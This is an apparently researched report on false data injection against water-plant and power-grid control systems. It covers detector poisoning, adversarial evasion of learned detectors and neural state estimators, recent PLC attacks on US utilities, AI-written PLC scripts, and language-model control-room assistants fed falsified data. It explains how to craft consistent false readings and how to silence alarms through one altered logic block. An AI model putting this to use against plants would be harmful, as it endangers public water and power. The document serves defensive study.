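These results may exaggerate the danger. The data were split randomly into training and test sets, so for most detectors the added readings came from the same attacks as the test readings and could be almost identical to them. A real attacker would have to get readings from the planned attack, or a very similar one, into the archive beforehand.

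In other respects, the test was too easy for the detectors. The researchers reset each alarm threshold using clean data in which attacks were correctly labelled, and few plants have such data. They also chose the additions at random or by a simple measure of similarity, without tailoring them to a detector. PCA's good result therefore doesn't show that it would withstand a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research by Rubinstein and others in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors in particular.

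Keeping the archive accurate is the obvious remedy. For the tank, engineers could also prevent retraining from widening the limit beyond what the flow meters' accuracy justifies, which would stop the 32-week attack in its first weeks.

### How well adversarial training works

Adversarial training suits classifiers that learn from labelled attacks, but Erba and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit a detector that learns only from normal readings, because the defender has no examples of attacks to add to the training data.

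Pasikhani and colleagues trained their detectors and their attacker in turn, so that each adapted to the other, and reported improvements of "5–8% or higher". Against the bolder attacker with no knowledge of the detector, the F1 score rose from about 0.59 to between 0.64 and 0.67, a gain of five to eight percentage points, or 9 to 14 percent of the original score. Almost all of that gain came from fewer false alarms, since recall stayed close to 0.70. Recall improved most against attackers with partial knowledge. An attacker who knew everything about the detector still evaded it more than nine times out of ten.

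Mustafa and colleagues tried a different form of the defence on SWaT. They used a technique from image recognition that starts by changing the inputs that most influence a classifier. They generated 112,480 altered samples from SWaT's recorded attacks, added them to the plant's normal data, and trained three types of classifier on the combined data.

The best classifier flagged 34,060 of the 53,900 attack readings, or 63 percent, without a false alarm. Another flagged none. The researchers had generated the training samples from the same attacks they used for testing, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle new attacks. It also doesn't show whether the generated samples would evade a detector in a plant, because the reported results cover only classifiers already trained on them.

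### Physical rules, ensembles and random sensor choice

A physical invariant is a rule that the process always obeys, such as the tank's water balance. If engineers write the rule from the plant's design, an attacker can't poison it through the training data. But an attacker can still satisfy the rule by falsifying the level and outflow together, so adding rules helps most when they involve sensors the attacker doesn't control. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend cross-checking several sensors on the same process. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, limits on how late a valve may respond and how fast a reading may change. Such limits might catch long delays, but a patient attacker could stay within them.

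An ensemble combines several detectors in the hope that an attack that fools one will not fool the others. In Pasikhani and colleagues' tests, averaging the scores of three neural networks gave an overall recall, the share of attack data detected, of 0.33. The average for their individual detectors, across both versions of the attacker and all three levels of knowledge, works out at about 0.38. The ensemble alone does not appear to have helped, though the two averages may not be exactly comparable. Adding adversarial training and a detector that also learned by trial and error raised recall to 0.52. Pasikhani and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rates for these combinations.

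In Erba and colleagues' experiments, false readings produced with one autoencoder also fooled other kinds of neural network, because all the networks had learned the same normal behaviour from the same sensors. Detectors that share their inputs therefore don't provide independent checks. If an attacker makes a tank's reported level consistent with its reported inflow and outflow, all of them will accept the false readings.

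Defenders could also have the detector check a different random selection of sensors each time. This might help because an autoencoder's score is an average across sensors, which can dilute one large error. Suppose readings range from 0 to 1 and the alarm threshold is 0.001. If one of 82 sensors is wrong by 0.28 and the rest match perfectly, the score is 0.28² ÷ 82, or about 0.00096, and no alarm sounds. Among ten sensors, the same error gives a score of 0.0078. A random selection of ten has only a 12 percent chance of including the false sensor, but 20 selections have about a 93 percent chance of including it at least once.

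That calculation makes the method look better than it is, because scores based on fewer sensors vary more and need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. A separate limit for each sensor would expose the same error without randomness. Random selection would mainly help by preventing an attacker with a copy of the detector from adjusting the false readings to one fixed score. None of these experiments tested that benefit, and random selection would not help against an attacker whose false readings all agree with one another.

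### Recordings and running plants

Most of the evidence comes from recorded or simulated data. Feng et al., Mustafa et al. and Ozbek et al. all used recordings. Researchers can use a recording to test whether a detector would accept a set of false readings, but not how the plant would respond to them or whether the attacker could deliver them on time.

Erba and colleagues also ran a live test at WADI. Their detector, running on 62 sensors, caught four of five manipulations of the plant's valves and pumps. When they repeated the manipulations with false readings calculated as the plant ran, it caught none, which shows that the calculation is fast enough for a real process. But they altered the readings in software instead of breaking into the network, and assumed an attacker who controlled all 62 sensors. The detector had also raised two ten-minute false alarms in the seven hours before the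 attacks, so operators might not have trusted it.

Umer and colleagues tested whether attacks that a computer generates from data can have physical effects. They launched 24 on the running SWaT plant, for between two and seven minutes each. Nineteen disturbed the process, for instance by adding too much of a chemical or making a tank's level climb. Two had no visible effect, and three turned out to describe normal operation. The researchers did not try to hide these attacks from a detector.

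All these plants are laboratory installations, and the evasion experiments assume that the attacker is already inside the network. Such an attacker may not need machine learning. An attacker who controls every reading can replay old data, as Stuxnet did, and one who only wants a blackout can open the breakers in full view of the operators, as in Ukraine in 2015. The calculated attacks matter most for an intruder who controls only part of a plant and wants to remain unnoticed for weeks.

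## Learned estimators and attack detectors in power grids

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in 2009 that a power grid's residual test cannot detect false readings that agree with one another. Researchers have since trained neural networks and other programs to recognise such readings, and some also want to use neural networks to estimate the grid's state. These programs catch some attacks that the residual test misses, but an attacker can also design false readings to mislead them.

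### Possible but unusual

The residual test checks only whether a set of readings is physically possible. A learned detector checks whether it is normal for the grid.

In the load redistribution example on the three-bus grid, the attacker kept the residual at zero while reporting loads of 72 and 68 MW at buses 2 and 3 instead of the true 60 and 80 MW. Suppose the two towns follow the same daily routine, so that the load at bus 3 is always about a third higher than at bus 2. In the false report, the load at bus 3 is 6 percent lower than at bus 2. A detector that has learned the usual ratio and allows a 10 percent deviation from it would raise an alarm. It would also raise a false alarm if a factory at bus 3 closed for the day.

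Some detectors look for unusual changes over time, and others for unusual combinations across the grid. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) compares one of each on a simulated 118-bus grid. The first predicts the next state estimate from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors with CUSUM. The second uses PCA to find eight patterns that describe how the grid's 235 state variables (voltages and angles) normally vary together, then measures how far each new estimate departs from those patterns.

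The attacker changed one angle gradually, keeping the residual unchanged. When the false angle grew by 0.05 degrees per step or more, the pattern detector caught every attack. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48 percent and the trend detector caught 14 percent. The trend detector also raised an alarm in 7 percent of the trials without an attack, so its 14 percent is little better than chance. It misses most slow attacks because the drift soon becomes part of the trend. The pattern detector responds to the size of the error however slowly it grows, but an attacker can evade it by shifting many angles together in a normal-looking pattern.

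Graph neural networks also look for unusual combinations of readings, using a map of which buses are connected. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) explains that ordinary neural networks lack this map, which makes it harder for them to assess a bus's readings in context.

### Passing two tests at once

An attacker who wants to evade a learned detector as well as the residual test has less freedom than someone altering a photograph. Suppose the attacker has already added Hc to the readings, which shifts the estimated angles by c without changing the residual. To mislead the detector, the attacker makes a further change, δ. An arbitrary δ would usually raise the residual, so it must also correspond to a change in the angles, d:

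δ = Hd

The readings are then z + H(c + d), and the residual is still unchanged. The attacker looks for the smallest d that makes the detector classify these readings as normal. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (2021) stated an equivalent condition for the total change. In one version of the 118-bus grid, the attacker can choose at most 117 angles, although the detector receives 490 readings.

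*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off between hiding an attack and preserving its purpose. In the three-bus grid, an attacker who must keep the total load constant and the ratio within 10 percent of normal can move only 3.6 MW of reported load from bus 3 to bus 2, instead of 12 MW. The dispatch software then loads line 1–3, which has a limit of 50 MW, to 51.2 MW instead of 54 MW. The learned detector has reduced the overload from 8 percent to 2.4 percent without raising an alarm.

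### Experiments with evasive attacks

Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to detect false data on a linear model of a 14-bus grid. Their attacker knew H and used the detector's output to improve the false data over eight rounds. The detector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for normal and attacked data, fell from 0.97 to 0.33. If half of the data come from attacks, a detector that labelled everything normal would also score 0.33.

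When some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26 percent of the evasive attacks. Adversarial training raised this to 53 percent but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary data. Hoque and colleagues generated the normal states for this test at random, so the detector had no daily load pattern to learn. A detector trained on realistic loads might do better.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* used more realistic loads and a weaker attacker. The researchers simulated a 300-bus grid with sensors at 87 buses. They took a year of hourly demand from PJM, an American grid operator, and divided it artificially among the buses. The attacker had no map of the grid or access to the detectors, and knew only the present and past readings of the sensors it controlled. A program learned from those readings how power and voltage normally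 move together, then generated false readings that followed the same relationships.

Ten learned detectors caught an average of 16 percent of these attacks, and the best caught 26 percent, even though they had been trained on examples of the same kind of attack. The detectors were set to raise false alarms about 5 percent of the time. In a control centre that ran its estimator every five minutes, as MISO did in 2003, that would mean about 15 false alarms a day.

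Attacks using only nine of the 87 sensors still evaded the detectors 82 percent of the time. Using all 87 lowered that rate slightly, to 78 percent, but almost doubled the distortion in the estimated loads.

### Does running both tests help?

A residual test and a learned detector have different weaknesses, so together they catch attacks that would evade one of them. In the 300-bus experiment, one older attack passed a residual test 96 percent of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor, but evaded the learned detectors only 12 percent of the time. Another older attack evaded an ordinary graph network 90 percent of the time, but a residual test caught about two thirds of its false readings. When the researchers gave the graph network measures of physical consistency as extra inputs, that attack's evasion rate fell to 12 percent.

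The new attack passed one common residual test 83 percent of the time and an average learned detector 84 percent of the time. Even if the two tests had caught entirely different attacks, 68 percent would have passed both.

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found a way to improve the residual test against attacks in which a neural network replaces the true readings with artificial ones. Such a network learns the regular relationships between readings but tends to leave out the meters' random errors, so its readings fit the grid model too well. On the 118-bus grid, the weighted sum of squared residuals was typically about 355 in normal operation and between 8 and 16 for the artificial readings, both below the alarm threshold of 401.

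A standard test, which ignores low residuals, caught at most 5 percent of these attacks on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids. A test that also flagged unusually low residuals caught 89 to 99 percent, with a similar false-alarm rate of about 4 percent. Learned detectors trained on the older Hc attacks did poorly. One type recognised those attacks almost perfectly but missed all the artificial readings.

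The improved test needs little extra computation because control centres already calculate the residual. Detection fell to between 70 and 88 percent in trials where the meters' errors didn't follow the assumed statistics. An attacker who adds Hc to the true readings keeps their random errors, so the residual is neither too high nor too low. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who adapt to the new test, for example by adding artificial meter errors.

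Defenders can also apply moving-target defence to the detector as well as to the power lines. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, started with an attacker who knew both H and the neural network used as a detector. They then tried a pool of ten differently trained networks that decide by majority vote, and combined it with changes to the reactance of some lines. The results for the 14-bus grid were:

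| Defence | Evasive attacks detected | Increase in generating cost |
|---|---|---|
| One network, hardened in any of four standard ways | 0% | None |
| Pool of ten networks | 94% | None |
| Small line changes, residual test only | 9% | 0.1% |
| Large line changes, residual test only | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| Small line changes and a pool of ten networks | Over 99% | 0.1% |

The combination also detected over 99 percent of evasive attacks on the 30-bus and 118-bus grids. Small line changes weren't enough for the residual test to detect the attacks, but they altered the relationship between the false readings and the grid enough for the retrained networks to detect them.

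The comparison favours the changing defences because the attacker knew the current version of each hardened network, but designed the attacks on the pool using only the original network from which the pool was made. An intruder inside the control centre might be able to copy the new networks and line values too, so Chen and colleagues propose replacing the pool regularly.

### Neural networks that estimate the state

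A neural estimator learns from examples to compute voltages and angles directly from the readings, rather than searching for the state that best fits them. This gives an attacker a second way to falsify the state, because a small change in the readings may cause the estimator to make a large error.

In *Adversarial False Data Injection Attack against Nonlinear AC State Estimation with ANN*, Liu and Shu (2019) attacked neural estimators for grids with 9, 14 and 30 buses, and described their work as the first study of such attacks. The attacker knew the grid, the neural network and the alarm threshold, and searched for the changes to meter readings that caused the largest angle error while keeping the residual below the threshold. An attacker who altered 10 percent of the readings by up to 10 percent succeeded in about 80 percent of cases. Finding the changes took less than three seconds.

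The threshold for a successful attack was low: an error of more than 1 percent in a voltage or 5 percent in an angle. For an angle of 2 degrees, an error of just over 0.1 degrees is enough. The experiment shows that an attacker can mislead the network, but not that the error would affect how operators run the grid.

Physics-informed neural networks are a proposed remedy. Their training penalizes estimates that violate the power-flow equations as well as estimates that differ from the known state. *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2025) reported that such a network was up to 93 percent more accurate than an ordinary one when an attacker manipulated the data of an important bus.

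*Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, tested harder attacks on the 118-bus grid. The attacker knew the grid model and falsified the power readings in a zone of 10 to 16 buses, by up to 75 percent in most cases. The false readings satisfied the power-flow equations within normal residual limits. The estimator, trained only on clean data, had an average error of 0.0040 under the basic attack and 0.0068 when the attacker also matched the usual residual at each bus. A network that gave the physics a fixed weight during training had errors of 0.0064 and 0.0176 under the same attacks. Each average gives equal weight to voltage error, measured as a fraction of the normal voltage, and angle error, measured in radians.

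The new training method reduced the overall error by 55 percent, but Falas and colleagues don't report the error without an attack, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining error the attack caused. The average also covers all 118 buses, most of which were outside the attacked zone, so the errors inside the zone may have been much larger.

Knowledge of the grid's physics isn't enough to detect a false state that obeys the same physics. A neural estimator resists such an attack mainly because training pulls its estimates towards states like those in its training data. This helps when the true state is ordinary and the false one is unusual. In a real emergency, however, the true state may be unusual, and the estimator could then show operators a grid that looks more normal than it is.

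### What the control centre would see

If an attack passed both tests in the three-bus grid, the screen would show line 1–3 at its limit of 50 MW while the line actually carried 51.2 MW, and operators would miss the overload. An attacker could also move reported load the other way, from bus 2 to bus 3. The screen would then show a false overload of about 2 percent, and operators would run the more expensive generator unnecessarily.

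In the 300-bus experiment, the errors in the estimated loads added up to an average of 4.1 gigawatts, or 22 percent of demand. This figure counts each misplaced megawatt twice, where it is missing and where it wrongly appears, so about 2 gigawatts of load appeared in the wrong place. The error in the total was only about 30 megawatts, so an operator who compared total demand with total generation would have noticed little. The researchers didn't simulate how dispatch software would respond, so they didn't show that any line would overload. Chu and colleagues' results for the Texas model suggest that overloads would be rare in a grid that follows the N-1 rule.

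None of these experiments took place in a working control centre. Chen and colleagues leave tests on real grids to future work and note that their detector raises an alarm but does not identify which meters were falsified.

A detector can also lose accuracy when operators switch a line out for maintenance, because every switch changes how the readings relate to the state. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) finds that detectors trained on raw readings fail after such a change, and that the size of the residual is more reliable across layouts. Conditions also drift without switching. On recorded attacks, Hoque and colleagues' detector scored 0.96 when they drew training and test data from the same periods, but 0.80 when they tested it only on the last quarter of each recording.

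Control centres still rely mainly on residual tests to detect false data, according to *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026). For now, the weaknesses of learned detectors matter more to utilities deciding whether to install one than to operators on shift.

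## Falsified screens and locked controllers at American utilities, 2023–2026

The intruders who attacked American utilities between 2023 and 2026 looked for PLCs that utilities had connected directly to the internet, and logged in. This was easier than getting past a detector, which experiments on evasion assume an attacker has to do. In 2023 the intruders covered operators' screens with a slogan. By 2026 attackers were altering displayed data, disabling alarms and locking utilities out of their own controllers.

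### November 2023: a slogan in place of the readings

In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began attacking Israeli-made Unitronics PLCs in the United States. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint advisory with American, Israeli, Canadian and British agencies, ties the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By January 2024 the attackers had compromised at least 75 U.S. devices, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater utilities. The devices had either a default password or no password.

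The attackers filled the screens that come with these PLCs with a page that began "You have been hacked, down with Israel", which hid the readings. They also replaced the PLCs' ladder logic, the program that determines how they respond to inputs, with one that had no inputs or outputs. On the example tank, a PLC running such a program would no longer read the level gauge or move the inlet valve.

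Other changes slowed the repair. The attackers renamed the devices, and engineers needed the correct name to connect remotely. They set the program to an older software version that the engineers' computers could not communicate with. They also disabled the functions for loading a new program, so staff could not remove the slogan remotely. In MITRE's terms, the utilities suffered a loss of view and a loss of control.

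The attack was obvious, which limited the harm, because staff who find a slogan on a screen know to check the equipment some other way. At Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, the attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line, with little effect on customers, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. The attackers seem to have wanted publicity more than damage, since CISA notes that several of their claims of attacks in Israel were false.

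### From March 2026: altered programs and displays

By March 2026, a quieter campaign had begun against water utilities, energy companies and local governments. On 7 April, six agencies described it in advisory AA26-097A, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They attribute the attacks to a group affiliated with Iran and think hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel probably explain the recent escalation.

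The attackers ran the manufacturers' own programming software on rented servers and used it to connect to exposed PLCs, as a maintenance engineer would. They copied the project files, which contain each PLC's program and settings. The April version of the advisory also reported that they had altered data on HMI and SCADA displays.

In an update on 22 July, the FBI and its partners reported that the attackers, after copying the project files, had changed or deleted parts of the programs and disabled "critical shutdown and alarm logic". Systems could therefore become unsafe without warning to the operators. The update also extended the list of targeted manufacturers beyond Rockwell Automation to include Schneider Electric and Siemens.

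At one victim, the attackers loaded a project file that kept the instructions for the equipment's ordinary work but added others that overrode the instructions for keeping the process within safe limits. The Unitronics program had immediately stopped a PLC from doing its job, but a PLC altered this way could run normally for months. Its operators might learn of the change only when they needed the missing protection.

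Some victims had to interrupt operations or lost money. The agencies don't name the victims or give an example of a false reading, so it's unclear whether the altered displays looked believable or led anyone to a wrong decision. The advisory is strong evidence that attackers have falsified displays at working American utilities, but much weaker evidence that they deceived an operator for long, as Stuxnet's makers apparently did.

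### How one altered block can silence many alarms

The attackers' changes included Add-On Instructions, Rockwell's name for blocks of logic that a programmer writes once and uses wherever the same task comes up. Other manufacturers' PLCs have similar blocks.

Suppose a utility has ten tanks like the example tank, and one PLC controls them all. The programmer writes a single block for high water. It takes in a tank's level and two limits, 3.3 m for sounding the alarm and 3.5 m for closing the inlet valve. It compares the level with the limits and returns whether to sound the alarm and whether to close the valve. The main program runs the block ten times in every scan, once with each tank's level and limits.

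An attacker changes the block so that both outputs are always "no". That one change disables ten alarms and ten automatic shut-offs. If the outlet of one tank closes, its level rises from 3.0 m by 0.2 m a minute. The alarm should sound after 90 seconds and the inlet should close after two and a half minutes, but neither happens, and the tank overflows after five minutes.

The main program looks unchanged. It still runs the block ten times with the correct levels and limits, and an operator who looks up the alarm limit on a screen still finds 3.3 m. Only someone who opens the block or compares it with a trusted copy would find the change. The July update therefore tells utilities to check their reusable blocks for alterations.

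In this version of the attack, the screen still shows the true level, so an operator who happened to look at the right tank in those five minutes would see the water rising. But operators with ten tanks to watch depend on the alarms, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. If the screen also gets its level from the altered block, the attacker can make the block report 3.0 m whatever level it receives, so the operator loses the true reading as well.

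The altered block receives correct inputs but ignores them, unlike Stuxnet's pressure attack, which fed false inputs to an intact program. A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve would still work, but a small utility that keeps all its shutdown logic in one PLC does not have that protection.

### July 2026: controllers that stopped answering

A wave of much cruder attacks began on 27 July, five days after the update. Attackers reached two older series of Rockwell PLCs over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. By 30 July, water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice issued with the Environmental Protection Agency.

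A SCADA server reaches a PLC by its network address. If attackers change that address, the server can't connect, and operators lose their readings even if the PLC is still running its program correctly. An engineer who finds the PLC at its new address still can't log in, because the attackers have also set a new password. If staff have to visit each site to restore the settings, the attack meets MITRE's definition of loss of view, though the attackers may not have damaged anything.

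According to the FBI's notice, the effect on the water supply depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, what that equipment did, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. If one PLC reads the example tank's gauge and moves its inlet valve, the level stays at 3.0 m while operators in the control room see nothing.

Many sites divide the work between PLCs. Suppose one PLC reads the gauge and sends the level over the network to a second, which moves the inlet valve. When an attacker changes the first PLC's address, the second stops receiving the level. If its program then closes the inlet, the tank's 6 m³ of water runs out in 15 minutes at normal demand, which can leave the town without water. If its program leaves the inlet as it was and demand falls by half, the tank overflows in ten minutes and can flood the site.

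Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure to the FBI. Low pressure can endanger health because untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and others ran their plants by hand, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

The lockouts affected more than 30 systems in Minnesota. The small city of Braham had its system back in about 90 minutes, a much milder outcome than flooding or a loss of pressure. A utility has time to reset a locked PLC if the device only reports readings or if staff can run the pumps by hand, but if the pumps depend on the PLC, the utility has to restore the water supply first.

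The FBI found that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may partly explain why so many utilities were affected within days. An attacker who succeeded at one utility could repeat the method at the contractor's other customers. Utilities that leave network setup to a contractor may not know that their PLCs are reachable from the internet.

CISA later counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July. That figure is hard to compare with the 75 Unitronics devices, because attackers didn't necessarily get into every system they targeted, and one utility may own several PLCs. The larger number doesn't by itself show that more utilities lost their view in 2026 than in 2023.

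At least one organisation also found differences in its ladder logic at several sites. An engineer who has restored a PLC's address and password can see its readings again, but still has to find out what program the PLC is running. Loading a backup made after the intrusion may not help, because it may contain the attacker's changes.

### Who was responsible

The agencies attribute the Unitronics attacks to a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard, and the campaign that began by March 2026 to an Iranian-affiliated group. They call the campaigns similar but do not say the same people carried them out. The notice of 30 July refers only to "malicious cyber actors". The July lockouts came soon after the Iranian-affiliated campaign and also exploited exposed Rockwell PLCs, but anyone can search the internet for such devices. The July attackers also chose different models and made no apparent effort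 to hide. TechRadar describes the attribution as uncertain, although some reports point to an Iranian group.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (30 November 2026) goes further than the agencies. It describes a single group, CyberAv3ngers, progressing from defacing HMIs to manipulating safety controls. The group targeted water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Unit 42, which worked with Siemens on the analysis, is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells industrial security products.

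According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of Unit 42's findings, the group prepared for 18 months, renting and rotating more than 65 servers and installing commercial engineering software on them. Between March and June 2026, it equipped one server with tools for another type of industrial equipment about once a month, and finally added a connection to SCADA software. On one day in November 2025, the group used nine servers to send 4,423 probes to 16 organisations, spreading the probes out to avoid setting off alerts.

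Unit 42 and the FBI evidently describe the same 2026 operation. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reproduces 23 server addresses from Unit 42's research, and 18 of them also appear in the agencies' advisory. The evidence linking this operation to the 2023 attacks is weaker. IntelFusions reports that the group had controlled one server since January 2024, the month the Unitronics attacks ended. That fits Unit 42's account but doesn't prove it, because a shared server from 2024 can't show who defaced screens two months earlier.

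ThreatRoundup points out that Unit 42 does not report that anyone received unsafe water. Unit 42's evidence concerns the attackers' preparations and methods more than their results. In *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, Geller (2026) reports that researchers are nevertheless more concerned about the group now that it has expanded its capabilities.

### How much an attacker has to know about the process

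ThreatRoundup warns that an attacker could change a small utility's chemical dosing while its screens keep showing normal readings. To do this convincingly, the attacker would need detailed knowledge of the plant as well as access to a PLC, as with Stuxnet or a covert attack.

Readings depend on one another and on things outside the control system, which can expose a falsified screen. Suppose a waterworks uses 20 litres of disinfectant a day from a 200-litre drum. An attacker doubles the dose and falsifies the displayed pump speed and disinfectant reading. The screen looks normal, but the drum is empty after five days instead of ten, and the worker who replaces it may wonder why. A hand-held test of the water could reveal the change much sooner. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to know what staff check by hand and how often.

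The methods used since 2023 demand very different amounts of this knowledge:

| Attacker's change | Knowledge of the process needed | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the screen with a message | None | An obvious attack |
| Change the PLC's address and password | None | Readings stop |
| Disable alarms and shut-offs | Which parts of the program protect the plant | Correct readings, but no warning |
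| Show normal readings during a dangerous change | How readings move together, and what staff can check elsewhere | A normal plant |

A stolen project file gives an attacker much of what they need to disable alarms. For the example tank, it would contain the program that compares the level with 3.5 m and closes the inlet. It may also label the inputs, so the attacker can tell which one is the level and which is the flow. It would probably not show that the rim is at 4.0 m, that a separate float switch protects the tank, or that someone drives past every morning and looks at the overflow pipe.

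It is easier to falsify readings convincingly at a small waterworks than at an enrichment plant or a refinery. A town may have only one well, one pump and one tower, so an attacker has few readings to keep consistent, and water levels are simple to calculate. An attacker who understands one system may also be able to apply that knowledge to others built by the same contractor.

Some deceptions can be brief. An attacker needs to hide the rising water for only five minutes to overflow the example tank. The attacker's knowledge of the process matters most when the damage takes days or weeks, because staff have many chances to notice a reading that doesn't fit.

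### AI-written scripts and process knowledge

In August 2026, five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens PLCs. Their advisory, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), does not identify the attackers. The attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed PLCs and AI to turn public information about known weaknesses into working code. The scripts look like legitimate monitoring tools but can read and change a PLC's memory, settings and program. The targeted models include safety controllers.

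The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but give no figures. The scripts rely on a public software library that handles communication with the PLCs, so an experienced programmer could have written something similar without AI. AI probably helps inexperienced attackers most, along with skilled ones who want to adapt a tool quickly when a defence blocks it. The intruders who falsified displays earlier in the year could use the manufacturers' standard software.

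An attacker with an AI-written script may be able to change a number in a PLC's memory without knowing whether it represents a tank level, a chlorine dose or the hours a pump has run. Changing it at random may cause a disruption, but it is unlikely to produce a believable false picture of the plant, because that requires knowing how the plant behaves.

The same scripts can also read values, which can help an attacker acquire that second kind of knowledge. The NSA and its partners think the activity is probably long-term reconnaissance, with the attackers using read access to understand their targets and prepare for later changes. Suppose a script records three unlabelled numbers from the example tank's PLC every minute for a day. One stays at 3.0, while the other two vary between 0.3 and 0.5 and rise and fall together. An engineer would soon guess that the three numbers are a level, an inflow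 and an outflow.

A program could make the same guess for hundreds of numbers, and Erba and colleagues' attack learned what normal data look like from recorded readings alone. An AI system that can write PLC code could presumably also explain a stolen project file to someone who has never worked in a waterworks. The agencies report that attackers used AI to write attack scripts, but do not report its use to plan a deception or calculate false readings.

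Recordings of normal operation also omit what an attacker most needs to know about a dangerous state. If the controller has always held the water near 3.0 m, the recordings can't show how high the tank's rim is or whether a float switch will close the inlet at 3.8 m. The attacker would have to learn this from drawings or someone who works there, or by raising the water and risking discovery.

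## Language-model assistants that read plant data for operators

Utilities, vendors and laboratories have begun testing language models as assistants for control-room operators. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions and write summaries in ordinary language. If it has access to plant data, an operator can ask it why a pressure is rising instead of searching through screens. But the assistant depends on the plant's instruments as much as the operator does, so false readings can mislead it, as they can a numerical detector. Written instructions can also mislead the assistant, whereas a numerical detector never receives them.

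### What the assistants do

eGridGPT, a laboratory prototype for power-grid control rooms, combines a language model with simulations of the grid. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation by an American energy laboratory, lists possible uses. One is handling floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Others are automating studies of possible outages, at 1,000 scenarios in half an hour, and reducing the number of displays.

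Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that California's grid operator has tried a language model on planned maintenance requests, aiming to verify them faster and give operators a better picture of the grid. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the developers consulted more than 200 staff, then trained the model on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. One person involved said they were "not really doing predictions".

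*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) also describes a test rig for small nuclear reactors, where software turned sensor values into sentences for OpenAI's GPT-4o model to analyse. The model quoted the values accurately, recommended changes in steps of 5 percent with 30-second pauses, and flagged contradictory readings such as negative flows.

Some control-room assistants forecast problems and may use AI other than language models. Honeywell (2025) reported that its assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. These are a vendor's preliminary results, and five events are too few to show how reliable the forecasts are.

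In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let language models choose actions in a simulated chemical plant. They tested four models on 20 scenarios with one or more faults, such as a failed pump. Without the models, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With a check on each proposed action, three of the models each reduced this to between five and eight. The smallest model had 13 stops without a check, seven when fixed rules screened its actions, and 15 when a language model screened them. The scenarios involved equipment faults rather than attacks, and the models could not bypass the plant's 11 separate safety functions.

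### Fluent explanations of false data

Suppose an attacker closes the example tank's outlet and freezes the level and outflow readings on the SCADA server. An operator asks the assistant whether the tank is behaving normally. The assistant retrieves a level of 3.0 m and an inflow and an outflow of 0.4 m³ a minute each, and explains that the level is steady because the flows match. The explanation follows from the data, but the tank is about to overflow. The explanation adds no evidence to what the screen already showed, though it may make the operator more confident.

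*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested language models with falsified grid data. The simulated local grid had 26 solar installations, and the operator had limited some of their output to keep the voltage below 105 percent of its normal value. The models had to decide whether to approve requests to relax those limits. An attacker falsified the installations' reports so that the estimated voltage was below the true value but the residual test rarely raised an alarm.

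Suppose the true voltage is 104.2 percent and a request would raise it by 1.2 points to 105.4 percent, which is too high. If false data lower the estimated voltage to 103.6 percent, the predicted result is 104.8 percent, and the request looks safe.

Xia first tested an automatic safety check that used the same data as the assistant would, and it approved 95 percent of the unsafe requests. The same false data can mislead both the assistant and the check, so their agreement is weak evidence that a request is safe. Reading the voltages from the solar installations a second time barely helped, because the attacker could falsify those readings too.

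Three of Anthropic's Claude models then made the decisions, and they could also read customers' electricity meters, which the attacker did not control. A simple program that trusted the estimate approved all 29 unsafe requests under each of two versions of the attack. The language models caused no voltage violation in 174 decisions on the same requests. Although nobody had told them to check, they read the customers' meters in 89 to 100 percent of all cases and cited readings that were higher than the estimate.

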